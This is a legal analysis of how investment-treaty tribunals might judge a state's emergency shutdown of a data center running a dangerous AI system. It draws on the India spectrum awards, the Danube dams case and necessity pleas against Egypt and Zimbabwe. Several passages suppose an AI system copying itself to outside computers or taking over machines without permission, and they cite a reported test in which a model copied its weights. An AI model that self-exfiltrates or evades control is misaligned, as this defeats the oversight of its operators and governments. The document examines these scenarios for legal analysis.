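The cases closest to a disabled data center arose after India canceled a satellite contract in 2011, citing its armed forces' need for the radio spectrum. Two groups of foreign shareholders sued under different treaties. One tribunal accepted India's essential security defense for 60 percent of the spectrum, and the other rejected it entirely. Both tribunals had to decide whether India had really acted for security reasons, and an operator would raise the same question about a shutdown. Neither case, however, involved an emergency or destroyed equipment.

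### The canceled satellite contract

In January 2005 Devas, an Indian company, leased capacity on two satellites from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. Devas planned to offer broadband and video to mobile users across the country. The lease gave it 90 percent of the satellites' capacity in the S-band, a range of radio frequencies that the military also wanted. Devas paid about US$13 million to reserve the capacity, and in 2008 Deutsche Telekom invested about US$75 million for roughly a fifth of the company.

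The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) in The Hague administered both treaty cases. PCA's *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2016), from the case brought by Devas's Mauritian shareholders, describes how the contract ended. The space agency began reviewing the contract in December 2009. On 31 May and 1 June 2010, an Indian newspaper suggested that Devas had obtained the spectrum secretly, while a scandal over mobile-phone licenses was already embarrassing the government. On 2 July, the Space Commission decided that the contract should end.

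A government law officer then advised that Antrix could invoke the contract's force majeure clause if the Cabinet adopted a formal policy on the spectrum. The clause excused a party from performing if a sovereign act prevented it from doing so.

Devas heard nothing about this for seven months. It kept meeting ministers and officials, and in September the head of the space agency told Devas's representatives that the first satellite would ship in December. On 17 February 2011 the Cabinet Committee on Security, chaired by the prime minister, annulled the contract. In its public statement, the committee referred to the needs of "defence, para-military forces, railways and other public utility services", and to "societal needs".

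### Devas: a defense that worked for 60 percent

The security clause in the India–Mauritius treaty covers action "directed to" protecting essential security interests. The shareholders argued that the word "essential" implied a necessity test, and that India also had to meet the conditions of customary necessity. The tribunal rejected the first argument because the clause does not mention necessity. It rejected the second because the clause preserves in very strong terms the state's right to take such action, and because India relied on that clause, not on the customary defense. The tribunal's president, Marc Lalonde, had sat on the CMS and Sempra tribunals, which applied the customary conditions to Argentina under a clause that did contain the word "necessary".

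India therefore had to show that canceling the contract served a truly essential security interest, and the tribunal promised it wide deference on that point. India did not have to prove that cancellation was the only option. An investor challenging such a decision would face a heavy burden, such as proving bad faith or showing that the measure was unrelated to essential security.

The tribunal had no doubt that India's motives were mixed. It thought fear of another scandal probably explained the "sudden frenzy" of June 2010. But it also thought political considerations influence public decisions all the time, and it judged India by the reasons given in the Cabinet Committee's statement. This helped India, because the statement mentioned neither the scandal nor the rival phone companies that wanted the spectrum.

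The statement also caused India's partial defeat, because it listed civilian uses alongside military ones. The tribunal did not see how tracking trains could be a matter of essential security. An Indian official had testified that "societal" needs included remote teaching, telemedicine and crop forecasting. India's witnesses said that "strategic" requirements meant military ones, but the Space Commission had written of "strategic requirements including societal ones".

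#### Where the 60 percent came from

The armed forces had asked for 17.5 MHz of spectrum up to 2012, another 40 MHz by 2017 and another 50 MHz by 2022. The total of 107.5 MHz is more than the 70 MHz that Antrix had offered Devas, according to the shareholders. On these figures, India could have claimed to need all 70 MHz.

The majority discounted the requests, observing that governments everywhere grant their armed forces only part of what they ask for. In 2014 Indian officials were still discussing whether to auction some of the spectrum to private companies, and by August 2015, when the first satellite went into orbit, India had not assigned the military any specific share. The majority concluded that a reasonable allocation for security "would not exceed 60%". India had expropriated the other 40 percent for ordinary public purposes and owed compensation for it.

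The figure of 60 is the majority's estimate of what India might reasonably have given the military if it had ever made the decision, and the award contains no calculation to support it. The third arbitrator, David Haigh, dissented on this point. According to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach*, he thought India's only settled aim had been to end the contract as cheaply as possible, so nobody could determine a reasonable share for security.

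His objection is hard to answer, because the arbitrators were poorly placed to decide how much spectrum the military would get if the government had not decided that itself. The majority's best defense is that the alternatives were worse. Rejecting India's plea entirely would have ignored military requests that went back years, while accepting it entirely would have let India take spectrum for train tracking without paying.

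#### Seven months of silence

All three arbitrators agreed that India had treated the investors unfairly between 2 July 2010, when the Space Commission made its decision, and 17 February 2011. India's successful security defense did not excuse this earlier breach. India argued that it could not share strategic information, but the tribunal replied that officials could have warned the shareholders that the contract was in jeopardy without revealing secrets. The shareholders could then have decided how much more money to risk, or proposed another solution.

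If a government suspects an AI system for weeks before it acts, the operator could have a separate claim for money it spent during that time in reliance on official reassurances, even if a security clause covers the shutdown. The host state could still argue that a warning would have reached the AI system or the people using it, an argument that was not available in Devas.

### Deutsche Telekom: a defense that failed

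Deutsche Telekom sued under the 1995 treaty between Germany and India, which allows prohibitions or restrictions "to the extent necessary for" the protection of essential security interests. The tribunal had the Devas award and both sides' comments on it before it decided.

In PCA's *Interim Award* (2017), the tribunal read the clause as covering only measures "principally targeted" at protecting an essential security interest and objectively required for that purpose. The tribunal would also consider whether India had reasonable alternatives that conflicted less with its international obligations. It gave India some deference because a government knows its own situation best. As IISD notes, the tribunal did not limit the clause to emergencies or require India to prove that it had no other option.

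The tribunal also reasoned that "essential" interests must be more important than an ordinary public purpose, because the security clause removes even the duty to pay for expropriated property.

#### The minutes of a meeting

India said its military needs had "crystallized" at a meeting between the armed forces and the space agency on 15 December 2009. The Devas award quotes only the amounts of spectrum the military requested there. The Deutsche Telekom tribunal examined a less redacted version of the minutes, which did not help India's case.

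The space agency had told the military that it could not supply more capacity in the band. The military had then agreed to look for other options, make the best use of the available capacity and study changes to a planned dedicated military satellite. Nobody at the meeting appears to have suggested taking the spectrum back from Devas. India produced no evidence of what the military's further study had found, or that anyone had considered its results before canceling the contract.

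India might have filled this gap with witnesses, but none of the ten people from the space agency who had attended the meeting testified. No one from the defense ministry testified either, nor did the space agency's former head, who had pushed for the cancellation. The witnesses who did appear had little first-hand knowledge, so the tribunal relied on the documents.

#### What officials wrote to one another

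Those documents contained many other reasons for ending the contract. Officials complained about severe penalties for late delivery, Devas's right to sublease capacity without approval, and unfairness to phone companies that used spectrum on the ground. In a secret note to the prime minister in April 2011, the cabinet secretary attributed the cancellation to "non-transparency and one-sided skew in risk sharing arrangements" and added that the space agency now had a satellite with no immediate commercial use.

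The tribunal also noted that the official explanation had narrowed. In July 2010 the Space Commission discussed military needs, civilian needs and the contract's terms. After the law officer advised on force majeure, the note to the Cabinet Committee listed only strategic and societal needs as the justification.

The tribunal rejected India's security defense and found that India had breached its promise of fair and equitable treatment.

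### Why the results differed

The treaties' wording explains part of the difference. A measure can be directed at security without being necessary for it, so India had less to prove against the Mauritian shareholders. If the Devas tribunal had applied the German treaty, it would have had to consider whether India had alternatives, and its finding that India had never assigned the spectrum to the military would have badly weakened India's defense.

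The tribunals also disagreed about what counts as evidence of a government's purpose. The Devas majority concentrated on the Cabinet Committee's decision, while the Deutsche Telekom tribunal examined the events before and after it. They differed most clearly over the cabinet secretary's note. The Devas tribunal dismissed it in a footnote because the Committee's decision had not given the reasons in the note. The Deutsche Telekom tribunal used it to show that dissatisfaction with the contract was a major reason for the cancellation.

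The second approach is more convincing on these facts, because a government that has taken legal advice on which reasons will excuse it from a contract is likely to cite those reasons in its announcement. But the Devas majority also had a point, because ministers may adopt a proposal for better reasons than the officials who drafted it, and a tribunal that searches years of government files for an improper motive will usually find one.

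An operator whose treaty resembles India's with Mauritius would therefore find it hard to challenge a shutdown order that mentioned only the AI system. An operator protected by a clause like the one in the German treaty would have more reason to demand the internal correspondence behind the order.

### What became of the two awards

Courts in the places of arbitration refused to set aside either award. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed India's challenge to the Deutsche Telekom award in December 2018, and The Hague Court of Appeal rejected its challenge to the Devas award in February 2021. By then both tribunals had set damages at about US$111 million for the Mauritian shareholders and US$93 million for Deutsche Telekom, before interest.

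India did not pay voluntarily, and it now argued that Devas had been a vehicle for fraud from the start. Its Supreme Court upheld the winding up of Devas on that ground in January 2022. That August, a Delhi court relied on similar reasoning to set aside a separate US$562.5 million award that Devas had won against Antrix under the contract itself.

The investors have had mixed results enforcing their awards in foreign courts. Singapore's Court of Appeal allowed Deutsche Telekom to enforce its award in December 2023, holding that India could not reopen questions the Swiss court had already decided. In April 2025 the English High Court held that joining the New York Convention did not by itself waive India's immunity from enforcement of the Devas award. An operator that defeats a security defense may therefore spend years trying to collect, and it should expect the state to look closely at how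 it obtained its permits.

### A blocked takeover and a seized property

In Global Telecom v. Canada (2020), an Egyptian company held non-voting shares in a Canadian mobile network and wanted to convert them into voting shares, which would have given it control. A national security review under the Investment Canada Act prevented this. The tribunal dismissed the company's claims. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* cites the award as an example of significant deference to a government's security decision.

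A host state would cite the case after an AI emergency, but tribunals have one reason to examine the disabling of a data center more closely. Canada refused to let an investor acquire more control than it already had. A government that disables a data center interferes with a business it has already admitted, and the owner may have spent billions of dollars in reliance on that admission.

Seda v. Colombia is closer on this point because the American investors lost property they already held. The dispute did not involve technology. Prosecutors suspected the land's earlier owners, and the investors said they had bought it in good faith. A data center owner could be in a similar position if the dangerous AI system belonged to a tenant. The investors' claim failed despite their good faith, because Colombia's self-judging clause required only a plausible connection to security.

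India would probably have done much better under Colombia's clause. The military's requests for spectrum were real, and reserving the band for government use was a plausible way to meet them. The missing witnesses and unexplored alternatives that hurt India against Deutsche Telekom would have mattered much less. The Cabinet Committee's references to railways and "societal needs" might still have hurt its case, because even a self-judging clause protects only security measures.

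### Three unresolved disputes

Chinese technology companies have started or threatened several newer claims. White & Case reviewed the state of these disputes in 2026.

| | Huawei and Sweden | Wingtech and the Netherlands | Hikvision and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Exclusion from the 5G mobile network in 2020 | Government intervention in the chipmaker Nexperia, Wingtech's Dutch subsidiary, in September 2025 | Order of June 2025 to cease all operations in Canada |
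| Security reason | Risk that the Chinese state could use the company's equipment for spying | Alleged improper transfer of European production assets, money and intellectual property | Chinese laws that oblige companies to assist state security bodies, and the resulting risk of spying |
| Treaty | China–Sweden BIT | China–Netherlands BIT | Canada–China BIT |
| Stage | ICSID arbitration pending since January 2022 | Notice of dispute; Dutch court proceedings continuing | Challenge in Canada's Federal Court; treaty claim threatened |

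Canada's order against Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker, most resembles a shutdown because it ended an existing business. Canada's stated concern was what Chinese law could require the company to do. A tribunal would have to decide how far a government may act on a risk that comes from an investor's nationality. It may not reach that question, because the Canada–China treaty excludes certain decisions under the Investment Canada Act from arbitration, including whether to permit an investment that is subject to a national security review. Hikvision would have to argue that an order to close an established business is not one of those decisions.

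The Nexperia case shows how a security measure can outlast the order that began it. The Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act, a law meant to secure essential supplies, to restrict the company's use of its assets. China responded by restricting exports of Nexperia's chips, which threatened production at European car factories. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November 2025, after about seven weeks. But an Amsterdam court had separately suspended the chief executive and placed most of the shares in a trust, and those measures remained in force. Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, could argue that the government's intervention led to all of its losses. The government would reply that an independent court had acted on evidence of mismanagement, although a state is also responsible for what its courts do.

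Huawei's case is the furthest advanced. Sweden can point out that its telecommunications regulator acted on assessments by the armed forces and the security service. The treaty dates from 1982, when few agreements contained an essential security clause. If Sweden can't rely on one, it will have to defend the exclusion mainly as fair and legitimate regulation. Huawei has also threatened arbitration against other states that restricted its 5G equipment, including Poland, so an award would interest other governments too.

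### The evidence after a shutdown

In the data center example, the host state's best evidence would be records that officials made before day 0. India had years of military papers about its need for spectrum, which helped it win partly in Devas. They helped less in Deutsche Telekom because none of them connected the need with the particular contract. A general report that advanced AI is dangerous would have the same weakness. The government would want a document showing that engineers had linked the threat to this site and explaining why leaving it running was unacceptable.

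It would also need witnesses to explain the documents. Neither tribunal heard from the officials most closely involved in India's decision, and both remarked on their absence. A government that wants to protect its intelligence sources could ask for a senior engineer to testify in a closed hearing. It should not send someone who learned about the shutdown afterwards.

The wording of the shutdown order could greatly affect how much the state has to pay. If the data center was also leaving nearby towns short of electricity, the minister might announce that the shutdown would protect the public from the AI system and free power for households. Under the Devas approach, a tribunal could then treat part of the shutdown as an ordinary public measure for which the state might have to pay. A power cut would be hard to divide into percentages, and a tribunal might prefer to ask whether the state would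 have cut the power because of the AI system alone. A one-sentence order that named only the danger from the AI system would avoid the problem.

Delay weakens the security explanation, especially if nothing new happened before the government acted. The Mauritian shareholders cited the International Court of Justice's decision on the American embargo against Nicaragua. The court had seen no evidence of how Nicaraguan policies that had been the same for four years had become a threat to essential security in May 1985. A host state that had known about the AI system for a year would have to explain what changed on day 0. A sudden jump in the system's abilities or an attempt by the system to copy itself would be a good explanation, but a critical newspaper article would not.

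The government's later treatment of the site would also be evidence of why it acted. India's failure to assign the spectrum to the military by 2015 weakened its case in Devas, because a government with an urgent need normally uses what it has taken. After an AI emergency, the equivalent step would be to inspect the servers. If the state cut the power and then waited 60 days to examine them, the operator could reasonably doubt that officials had feared what was on them. The doubt would be stronger if a ministry had spent those weeks negotiating to move the operator's customers to a domestic company.

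## How could a state prove that an AI emergency was a grave and imminent peril?

Argentina's crisis was visible in the riots and the run on the banks. The evidence of an AI emergency might consist of server logs, test results and an intelligence report, and few people outside the government might have noticed anything wrong. If the shutdown worked, the host state has to prove that it prevented a disaster.

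The state most needs to prove a grave and imminent peril if it pleads customary necessity. It has to show much less under a self-judging clause. If it relies only on its police powers, it will still want to show that the danger was real.

### The Danube dams

The leading decision on proof of peril concerns a dam project on the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build locks and power plants, mainly at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it. It pleaded "ecological necessity" because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and for the groundwater, plants and animals of the river plain.

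In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. It readily accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but not that Hungary had faced a grave and imminent peril. The court said a peril must be "duly established at the relevant point in time", so fearing that one might exist is not enough. Imminence means that the danger is close, which "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". The court also held that the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

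Hungary's evidence had several weaknesses. The dangers from the reservoir at Nagymaros were mostly long-term and depended on how intensively the Gabčíkovo power plant would run, which the two countries had not finally settled. Hungary also feared that the river would erode its bed downstream and threaten Budapest's water. But people extracting building materials had already deepened part of the riverbed before 1980, so the project was not the only source of that danger. For Gabčíkovo, the court relied on a June 1989 report in which a committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences wrote that a trustworthy forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after construction ended.

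An operator could look for similar weaknesses after an AI emergency. If the AI system would have become dangerous only with permissions that the operator had not yet decided to grant, the peril might be too uncertain. If the system was already running in ten other countries, the operator could argue that this data center added little to the danger. A memo from the government's AI institute saying it needed six more months of tests to tell whether the system was dangerous might damage the state's case most.

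The host state has one clear advantage over Hungary, which feared slow natural processes, because an AI system might copy itself to other computers within hours. The court also accepted that a distant harm can be imminent once it is established to be certain and inevitable. That exception would rarely help in an AI case, since few experts would testify that a catastrophe ten years away was inevitable.

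### How much uncertainty is allowed?

The International Law Commission took a somewhat more flexible view in its 2001 commentary on Article 25. It agreed that a state must establish the peril objectively, but recognized that informed experts may disagree about whether a danger exists and that by definition the peril will not yet have occurred. Some uncertainty about the future does not rule out the plea if the state clearly establishes the peril "on the basis of the evidence reasonably available at the time".

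A tribunal applying this standard would have to separate doubt about the facts from doubt about the future. Suppose it is 70 percent sure that the logs show the AI system trying to copy itself to outside computers. It also accepts expert evidence that a successful copy would have had a 10 percent chance of causing a national blackout. Investment tribunals usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not, so the state has proved the attempt. The 10 percent figure describes how large the danger was, and the tribunal must still decide whether that was enough to make it a grave and imminent peril.

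No known decision sets a minimum probability of harm. The host state could point out that the court in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros linked "peril" to "risk" and distinguished it from damage that has already occurred. The operator would answer that the court required much more than a possibility. A tribunal might reasonably accept a lower probability when the possible harm is worse, but neither the court nor the Commission said so. Scholars have asked why the court did not apply the precautionary principle, which supports early action against serious but uncertain harm and has gained influence since the 1997 judgment.

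### What the evidence might show

#### Harm already under way

The host state's case would be strongest if the AI system were already causing serious harm, such as by disrupting hospitals, and investigators had traced that harm to the data center.

The Commission's commentary gives an example of a government destroying foreign property to stop visible harm. In 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian oil tanker carrying 117,000 tons of crude, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After other attempts to limit the damage failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

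In an AI emergency, the state would have to prove that the data center's servers were causing the outages. That link would be harder to see than the link between an oil spill and the ship it came from. The operator might blame ordinary criminals or a software fault elsewhere, so the state would want records from the affected hospitals and telecommunications companies as well as from the data center.

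#### A detected attempt

The next strongest evidence would be an attempt that did no serious damage, such as the AI system trying to copy itself or take over computers it had no permission to use. This would show that the danger was more than theoretical.

The state and the investor would probably disagree about what the logs meant. A misconfigured backup can look suspicious, and a person might have told the system to do what it did. The tribunal would want the original logs and an independent engineer's interpretation of them. It would also ask why officials expected another attempt to succeed. If routine security had easily stopped the first one, the peril might not have been imminent.

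#### Dangerous abilities in tests

Tests can show what an AI system is able to do without showing that it was about to do it. In May 2025, for example, the AI developer Anthropic reported that in a few test scenarios its model Claude Opus 4 had made unauthorized copies of its weights on outside servers. The opportunities were fictional, and Anthropic said such behavior appeared only in extreme circumstances.

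Some researchers doubt how much tests of this kind prove. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on "scheming" AI systems with 1960s and 1970s experiments that seemed to show apes learning language. They argued that both fields relied too heavily on anecdotes and too readily attributed human traits to their subjects. An operator's expert could make the same criticism of a government test, especially if the testers had instructed the system to pursue a goal at any cost.

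Test results would be more persuasive if the operator's servers ran the same system that was tested, with similar access to outside networks. The state's case would be stronger still if engineers then saw something in the logs that the tests had predicted.

#### Expert warnings alone

A general warning from experts would probably not be enough to prove the peril. The most authoritative warning available to a government may be the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated members of its advisory panel.

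Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Some experts considered a loss of control implausible, while others thought it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the harm could be.

An operator could cite this conclusion against a government that had acted in February 2026, when the report came out. It would be weaker evidence about a later shutdown, because developers have since released more capable models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report contains no specific policy recommendations, so it does not set out when governments should act.

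*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority. The operator could argue that a government can hardly have established a peril that scientists are still learning to measure. The state's best answer would be that it relied on what its engineers had seen at this site and did not need a general method for measuring the risk.

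### When experts disagree

In Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, both governments submitted large amounts of scientific evidence. The court studied it but found it did not need to decide whose science was better, because even Hungary's own material left the danger uncertain.

Investment tribunals also try to avoid settling scientific disputes. In Methanex, the tribunal accepted that California had relied on a serious scientific study, although other scientists might disagree with it in good faith. The Chemtura tribunal did not think it should second-guess the science of a specialized regulator, and the Philip Morris tribunal showed Uruguay similar deference.

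Those tribunals were deciding whether the state had broken a promise in the treaty. A state that pleads necessity has to prove that the peril existed, so disagreement about the peril could defeat the plea even if it would not make a regulation unlawful. *The Challenge of Scientific Uncertainty in Future Investment Disputes* suggests that the court's approach might also influence how tribunals judge whether emergency measures were reasonable. That influence would make it harder for governments to act early, and *Philip Morris* is a good argument against it.

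Arbitrators can appoint their own technical expert or question both sides' experts together. Finding a neutral expert may be difficult, because many people who understand the most advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them. Some of those companies may compete with the operator or rent its servers.

### Secret and missing evidence

The host state may want to keep its best evidence secret. In Corfu Channel (1949), Britain cited naval secrecy and refused to give the International Court of Justice the orders for its warships' passage through Albanian waters. The court did not hold the refusal against Britain and judged the passage by what had happened.

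A state pleading necessity cannot rely much on that decision, because it has to prove the peril and cannot do so with documents the tribunal never sees. Under the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many tribunals use as a guide, a tribunal may excuse a party from producing documents that a government has classified as secret if the tribunal finds the reasons compelling. But if a party withholds a document without a satisfactory explanation, the tribunal may infer that the document would have hurt that party's case.

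The state could offer redacted logs, or let a neutral expert with a security clearance examine the originals and report to the tribunal. The operator would reasonably complain that it could not challenge evidence it had not seen. The operator could also cite another part of Corfu Channel, where the court allowed more use of circumstantial evidence when one state had exclusive control of the site of the events. After a shutdown, the host state may be the only party with access to the data center.

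#### Evidence lost in the shutdown

Wiping or destroying the servers may also destroy the best evidence of what was on them. If the logs existed only on those machines, neither side could later show what the AI system had been doing.

The tribunal would ask why nobody had saved the logs before the shutdown. The state would have a good explanation if it had only minutes to act, but a poor one if officials had waited ten hours for a minister's signature. Engineers could copy the logs without preserving the AI model, and a telecommunications company might have its own record of the site's traffic.

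The operator should also preserve its records, including any at its other sites. If it deleted logs after hearing about the investigation, it would have little basis to complain that the state's evidence was incomplete.

### What if the danger turns out to have been false?

A tribunal should judge the peril by what the state could have known when it acted. According to IISD's account, the tribunal in Electrabel v. Hungary, a case about electricity prices, took a similar approach to claims of arbitrary treatment. It applied an objective test based on the circumstances at the time, and asked whether Hungary had a rational policy and had acted reasonably in relation to that policy.

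Suppose inspectors discover on day 10 that the alarming traffic came from a faulty backup program. If competent engineers could not have known this on day 0, the state could reasonably argue that it had still established a peril under the Commission's wording. The operator would reply that the court in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros required a "real" peril and that this one never existed. The operator's argument would be stronger if a twenty-minute call to its control room would have revealed the mistake, because the correct explanation would then have been reasonably available.

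A government might shut down a data center on a vague suspicion and find proof of a dangerous AI system two weeks later. That discovery might not be enough to support a plea of necessity, because the peril must be established when the state acts. It would still be useful evidence, especially if it confirmed a specific concern that officials had recorded when they ordered the shutdown.

The government's behavior just before the shutdown also matters. Hungary asked to speed up the dam project in 1989, three months before it suspended the work. The court mentioned this when it found that Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of. An operator could use similar evidence to question whether there was a peril, for example if the government had signed a contract to use the same AI system a week before day 0.

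### What the COVID-19 claims add

No known published award in an investment treaty case has decided whether a COVID-19 measure met the test of necessity, although the pandemic seemed likely to produce awards on how far a state may go in an emergency that scientists do not yet fully understand.

ADP and Vinci v. Chile came fairly close. Two French companies, ADP International and Vinci Airports, owned shares in the company that ran Santiago's airport under a twenty-year concession. When the pandemic cut air traffic, that company asked for compensation or a change to its contract. The government answered that the company had accepted the risk of such losses.

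According to Diario Oficial de la República de Chile's *Aprueba avenimiento que se indica para el término del caso ADP International* (2026), the shareholders took Chile to ICSID in August 2021 and eventually claimed US$428.2 million plus interest. They argued that Chile had breached its promises of fair and equitable treatment and full protection and security by failing to keep their investment viable. Chile objected to the tribunal's jurisdiction. It also argued that it had cooperated with the airport company throughout the pandemic and that the treaty did not guarantee a profit.

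The tribunal held a hearing in June 2024, but the parties settled in January 2026 without a ruling on the claims. Chile agreed to extend the concession by 36 months and to take 73 percent of the airport's revenue during the extension, instead of 77.6 percent. By then a domestic arbitration panel had found that the pandemic had upset the balance of the contract, and had told the parties to renegotiate it.

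The Chilean dispute was mainly about who should bear the cost of the pandemic. A data center operator would have a more direct complaint, because the state would have caused the loss by ordering the shutdown. But the case shows how an operator with a government contract might obtain a longer lease or lower payments even without a ruling on the danger.

*Komaksavia v. Moldova*, sometimes listed with the pandemic cases, offers even less guidance. UNCTAD describes it as a dispute over the termination of an airport concession for alleged breaches of contract, and the tribunal declined jurisdiction in August 2022.

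Legal scholars had no awards on pandemic measures to draw on, so they predicted how tribunals would treat them. *Police Powers in a Pandemic* concludes that it should be very difficult to show that regulation to limit the crisis breached an investment treaty. Collins, in *Responses to the Covid-19 Pandemic*, considers two customary defenses, necessity and force majeure. Force majeure would be a poor fit for a deliberate shutdown, because it applies when an event beyond a state's control makes it materially impossible for the state to perform its obligation.

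States that closed businesses during the pandemic could also cite the World Health Organization's January 2020 declaration of an international emergency and the deaths that hospitals around the world were reporting. A government in an AI emergency might lack such evidence, and no international body has a comparable role in declaring AI emergencies. A host state could partly make up for this by asking another government's AI experts to examine the logs before the shutdown, or as soon as possible afterwards.

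### The American order of June 2026

The United States has already restricted AI models on security grounds at very short notice. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

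Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had kept from most users because of cybersecurity fears. Anthropic said the order did not specify the government's security concerns. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe AI systems, but wanted them to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

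Two days later, a senior official explained the government's decision by accusing Anthropic of "recklessness" in how it had responded to concerns about vulnerabilities, as reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns.

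Anthropic, an American company, could not have brought an investment treaty claim against its home state. The order restricted access to software and did not disable a data center. No arbitral tribunal is known to have examined whether the danger was real.

If a host state gave a foreign operator a similar order, its public explanation would be weak evidence of a grave and imminent peril, because accusing a company of handling vulnerabilities recklessly does not establish what harm was about to occur. The quick reversal could support either side. The government could argue that it acted cautiously and lifted the restrictions as soon as it was satisfied, while the operator could argue that an eighteen-day review showed the order was unnecessary. The tribunal would need to see what officials knew on the day they issued the order and what changed before they lifted it.

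## Would the shutdown pass the necessity tests?

Even if the tribunal accepts that the AI system posed a grave and imminent peril, the host state must still show under customary law that the shutdown was the only way to deal with the peril and did not seriously damage certain interests abroad. The defense also fails if the state contributed substantially to the emergency. Under a clause like Article XI of the US–Argentina BIT, the state must show that the shutdown was necessary for public order or essential security. No known award applies either test to a disabled data center, so any answer is a prediction based on other cases.

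Besides Argentina, at least Bolivia, Egypt and Zimbabwe have pleaded necessity against investors under BITs, according to *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity*. The awards against Egypt and Zimbabwe are the most useful here because both tribunals examined the customary conditions in detail.

### Two failed pleas

Unión Fenosa Gas, a joint venture of a Spanish and an Italian energy company, ran a gas export plant in Damietta, Egypt. It bought its gas from the state petroleum company under a 2000 contract. Supplies became unreliable in 2006 and had almost stopped by 2012. Egypt blamed the 2011 revolution and argued that it had to keep gas for domestic power stations to prevent blackouts and further unrest.

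The tribunal in ICSID's *Unión Fenosa Gas, S.A. v. Arab Republic of Egypt* (2018) compared what different users had lost. In 2012–2013 Egypt cut gas deliveries to industry by 12 percent, to power stations by 14 percent, and to Damietta by 60 percent, which left Unión Fenosa with 96 percent less gas for export than its contract promised. The tribunal reasoned that if cutting off Damietta had been the only way to cope, Egypt would have had to cut deliveries to other commercial users just as much. The cuts had also begun long before the revolution and continued after it ended. Petroleum Africa's *Egypt Ordered to Pay Union Fenosa $2 Billion* (2018) reports the award. In *The 2011 Egyptian Revolution and the Defence of Necessity*, Lee sees it as part of a trend of strict rulings on the "only way" condition.

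According to UNCTAD's *von Pezold and others v. Zimbabwe*, the von Pezold family owned three estates in Zimbabwe that produced tobacco, timber, tea, coffee and macadamia nuts. War veterans and other settlers began occupying farms in 2000. The government responded with a fast-track land reform and took the estates without compensation in 2005. It later argued that a state of necessity had lasted from February 2000 to March 2013.

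In its 2015 ICSID award, the tribunal found that Zimbabwe failed every condition examined in detail. It found that the occupations had threatened the governing party, not the state, and that the police could have stopped them. Zimbabwe also relied on its economic collapse, but that came after the land reform and so could not have been the reason for the reform.

A host state that has proved a real AI danger is in a better position than either government was, because both tribunals doubted that any genuine peril had caused the governments' measures. The host state would still have to explain why it chose a shutdown over other measures.

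### Was there another way to stop the system?

In the running example, the government could have asked the operator to act, disconnected one hall, cut off the whole site, or destroyed machines. A plea of customary necessity fails if the state had another lawful option, even a costlier one. If disconnecting one hall would have been ordinary safety regulation and no breach of the treaty, it counts as a lawful alternative to closing all of them, and the host state's plea could fail.

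#### Asking the operator

The operator can probably shut down a single AI system within minutes and leave its other customers running. If officials ask for this and the operator refuses, the state no longer has this option, and the refusal is strong evidence for its necessity defense.

The defense is harder to assess if the government never asked the operator to shut the system down. The government could cite Continental Casualty, in which the ICSID tribunal doubted that negotiations count as an alternative measure, because their results are uncertain. But that case concerned open-ended talks with Argentina's provinces and international lenders, whereas a call to a control room with a one-hour deadline produces an answer within the hour. The state would need a specific reason for not calling, such as evidence that an employee was helping the system or that the system could read the operator's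 messages.

#### One hall or the whole site

Suppose the site has ten halls that earn the same revenue. Disconnecting one for the thirty days of danger costs the operator US$4 million, while disconnecting all ten costs US$40 million. If the system was confined to one hall, the state will struggle to justify the other US$36 million in losses, even if isolating that hall meant flying in engineers overnight.

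The state's best answer is that a measure is not an alternative if it leaves the danger in place. Switching off one hall would not have protected anyone if the halls shared an internal network, or if nobody could tell which of them held a copy. The operator may then suggest that the state could have cut the site's outside connections and left the power on. That would also have stopped customers' services, but it would have preserved the logs and made restarting easier. Engineers would have to judge whether it would have been enough, based on what the system could still do once isolated.

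#### Destroying the machines

The state must justify destroying the servers separately from cutting the power. In LG&E, the tribunal referred to the International Law Commission's view that an act going beyond what is strictly necessary remains wrongful, even if necessity excuses the rest. Servers without power cannot run anything, so the state has to explain what danger remained that only destruction could remove, such as an imminent attempt by armed supporters to retake the building and restart the system. Without such an explanation, the US$300 million claim probably survives a plea of customary necessity, even if the power cut was fully excused.

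#### Showing that officials considered the options

Zimbabwe told its tribunal that the only alternative to land reform was bloodshed. The tribunal replied that Zimbabwe had offered no evidence of the specific measures it could have tried or of its reasons for rejecting them. It mentioned two possibilities, a Zimbabwean High Court order for the police to end the occupations and a British offer of £36 million on condition that the occupations and violence stopped first.

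The tribunal expected proof of "a rigorous process of assessing all possible alternatives". That is a reasonable demand when an emergency is said to have lasted thirteen years, but it poorly suits a government that has to act the same day. In an emergency measured in hours, a page of notes from day 0 should be enough if it lists each option, the time and the reason for rejecting it. If a government cannot produce even that, a tribunal may suspect that it chose the broadest shutdown without first considering narrower measures.

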